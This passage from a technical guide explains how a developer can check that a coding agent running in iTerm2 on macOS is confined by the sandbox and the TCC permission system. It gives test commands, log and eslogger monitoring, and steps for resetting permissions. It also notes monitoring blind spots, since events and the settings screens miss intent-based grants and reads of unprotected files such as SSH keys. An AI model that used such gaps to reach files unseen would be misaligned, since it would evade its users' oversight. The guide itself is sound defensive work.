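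### Checking the result

First, `launchctl procinfo` with the agent's process ID should show iTerm2 as the responsible program. The developer can then ask the agent to run three harmless commands:

| Command | Expected result | Likely cause if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| `ls ~/Library/Mail` | An error and no prompt | iTerm2 has Full Disk Access |
| `ls ~/Documents` | A prompt naming iTerm2, then an error after Don't Allow | An old grant, Full Disk Access or access stored through intent |
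| `cat ~/.ssh/known_hosts` | An error or a refusal | A missing rule or an inactive sandbox |

The agent has to run these commands itself, because shell commands that a user types after `!` in Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox and so don't test it.

Kevin Elliott, an Apple support engineer, recommends a similar check for backup apps in *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*. macOS has no function an app can call to check whether it has Full Disk Access, so he advises trying to access the locations that matter. Some apps used to test for the permission by opening the user's TCC database, but in macOS 27 this fails even with Full Disk Access.

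**System Settings.** In Privacy & Security, iTerm2 should be absent or switched off under Full Disk Access, Files & Folders, Automation and the settings for controlling the Mac. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can’t trust Privacy & Security* (2026) shows that these lists omit access granted through user intent. The same blog found that no switch appears for revoking an app's access to iCloud Drive after a user allows it.

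Swif, which makes device management software, says macOS keeps permission decisions made through device management in a separate database and doesn't show them in the privacy settings. Developers on company Macs should therefore also check the installed profiles under General > Device Management.

**The system log.** Apple suggests this command for finding the responsible app while a request is happening:

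`log stream --debug --predicate 'subsystem == "com.apple.TCC" AND eventMessage BEGINSWITH "AttributionChain"'`

The developer can leave it running in Terminal while the agent tries to list the Documents folder. The output should identify iTerm2. The output won't show access granted through user intent or reads of files that TCC doesn't protect, such as SSH keys.

**TCC events.** On macOS 15.4 and later, `sudo eslogger tcc_modify` prints an event when a TCC permission changes, but the terminal running it needs Full Disk Access. That is too much access to grant for a single check, so the events are better suited to a company's monitoring software.

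Each event includes the service, the app and the new decision. Events record changes to permissions, not each use of them, so an agent that uses an existing permission produces no event. Objective-See also saw no event when macOS refused a screen recording without prompting. A developer reports in *New TCC Modify syestem extension event doesn't send svent* that direct edits to the database don't trigger an event either.

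### When a change doesn't work

A change to Full Disk Access may appear not to work until the developer restarts the terminal app. An agent in tmux can keep running after the terminal quits, so the developer should also end any tmux sessions before testing again.

`tccutil` is the usual tool for clearing a bad permission decision, but Tsai notes that its manual page hasn't changed since 2012 and that useful service names such as `SystemPolicyAllFiles` and `SystemPolicyDocumentsFolder` aren't documented. Resetting `All` for one app avoids guessing the name, but the user then has to restore every permission the app still needs.

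When a reset fails, users may have to start the Mac in Recovery mode and turn off System Integrity Protection to repair the TCC database. They must then set every app's permissions again. Sometimes only reinstalling macOS helps. A developer who only wants to run an agent with fewer permissions would do better to switch to another terminal app.

Grants can also disappear. In *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, Tsai describes repeated prompts to let the same apps into Documents, although he hadn't reset anything. A new prompt for iTerm2 therefore doesn't prove that the agent has done something new, but the developer should still refuse it.

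Access stored through intent is the hardest to remove. The Eclectic Light Company recommended running `tccutil reset All` and restarting, but this didn't work for a reader of Tsai's blog, who had to start the Mac from another volume and delete the `com.apple.macl` attribute from the Documents folder.
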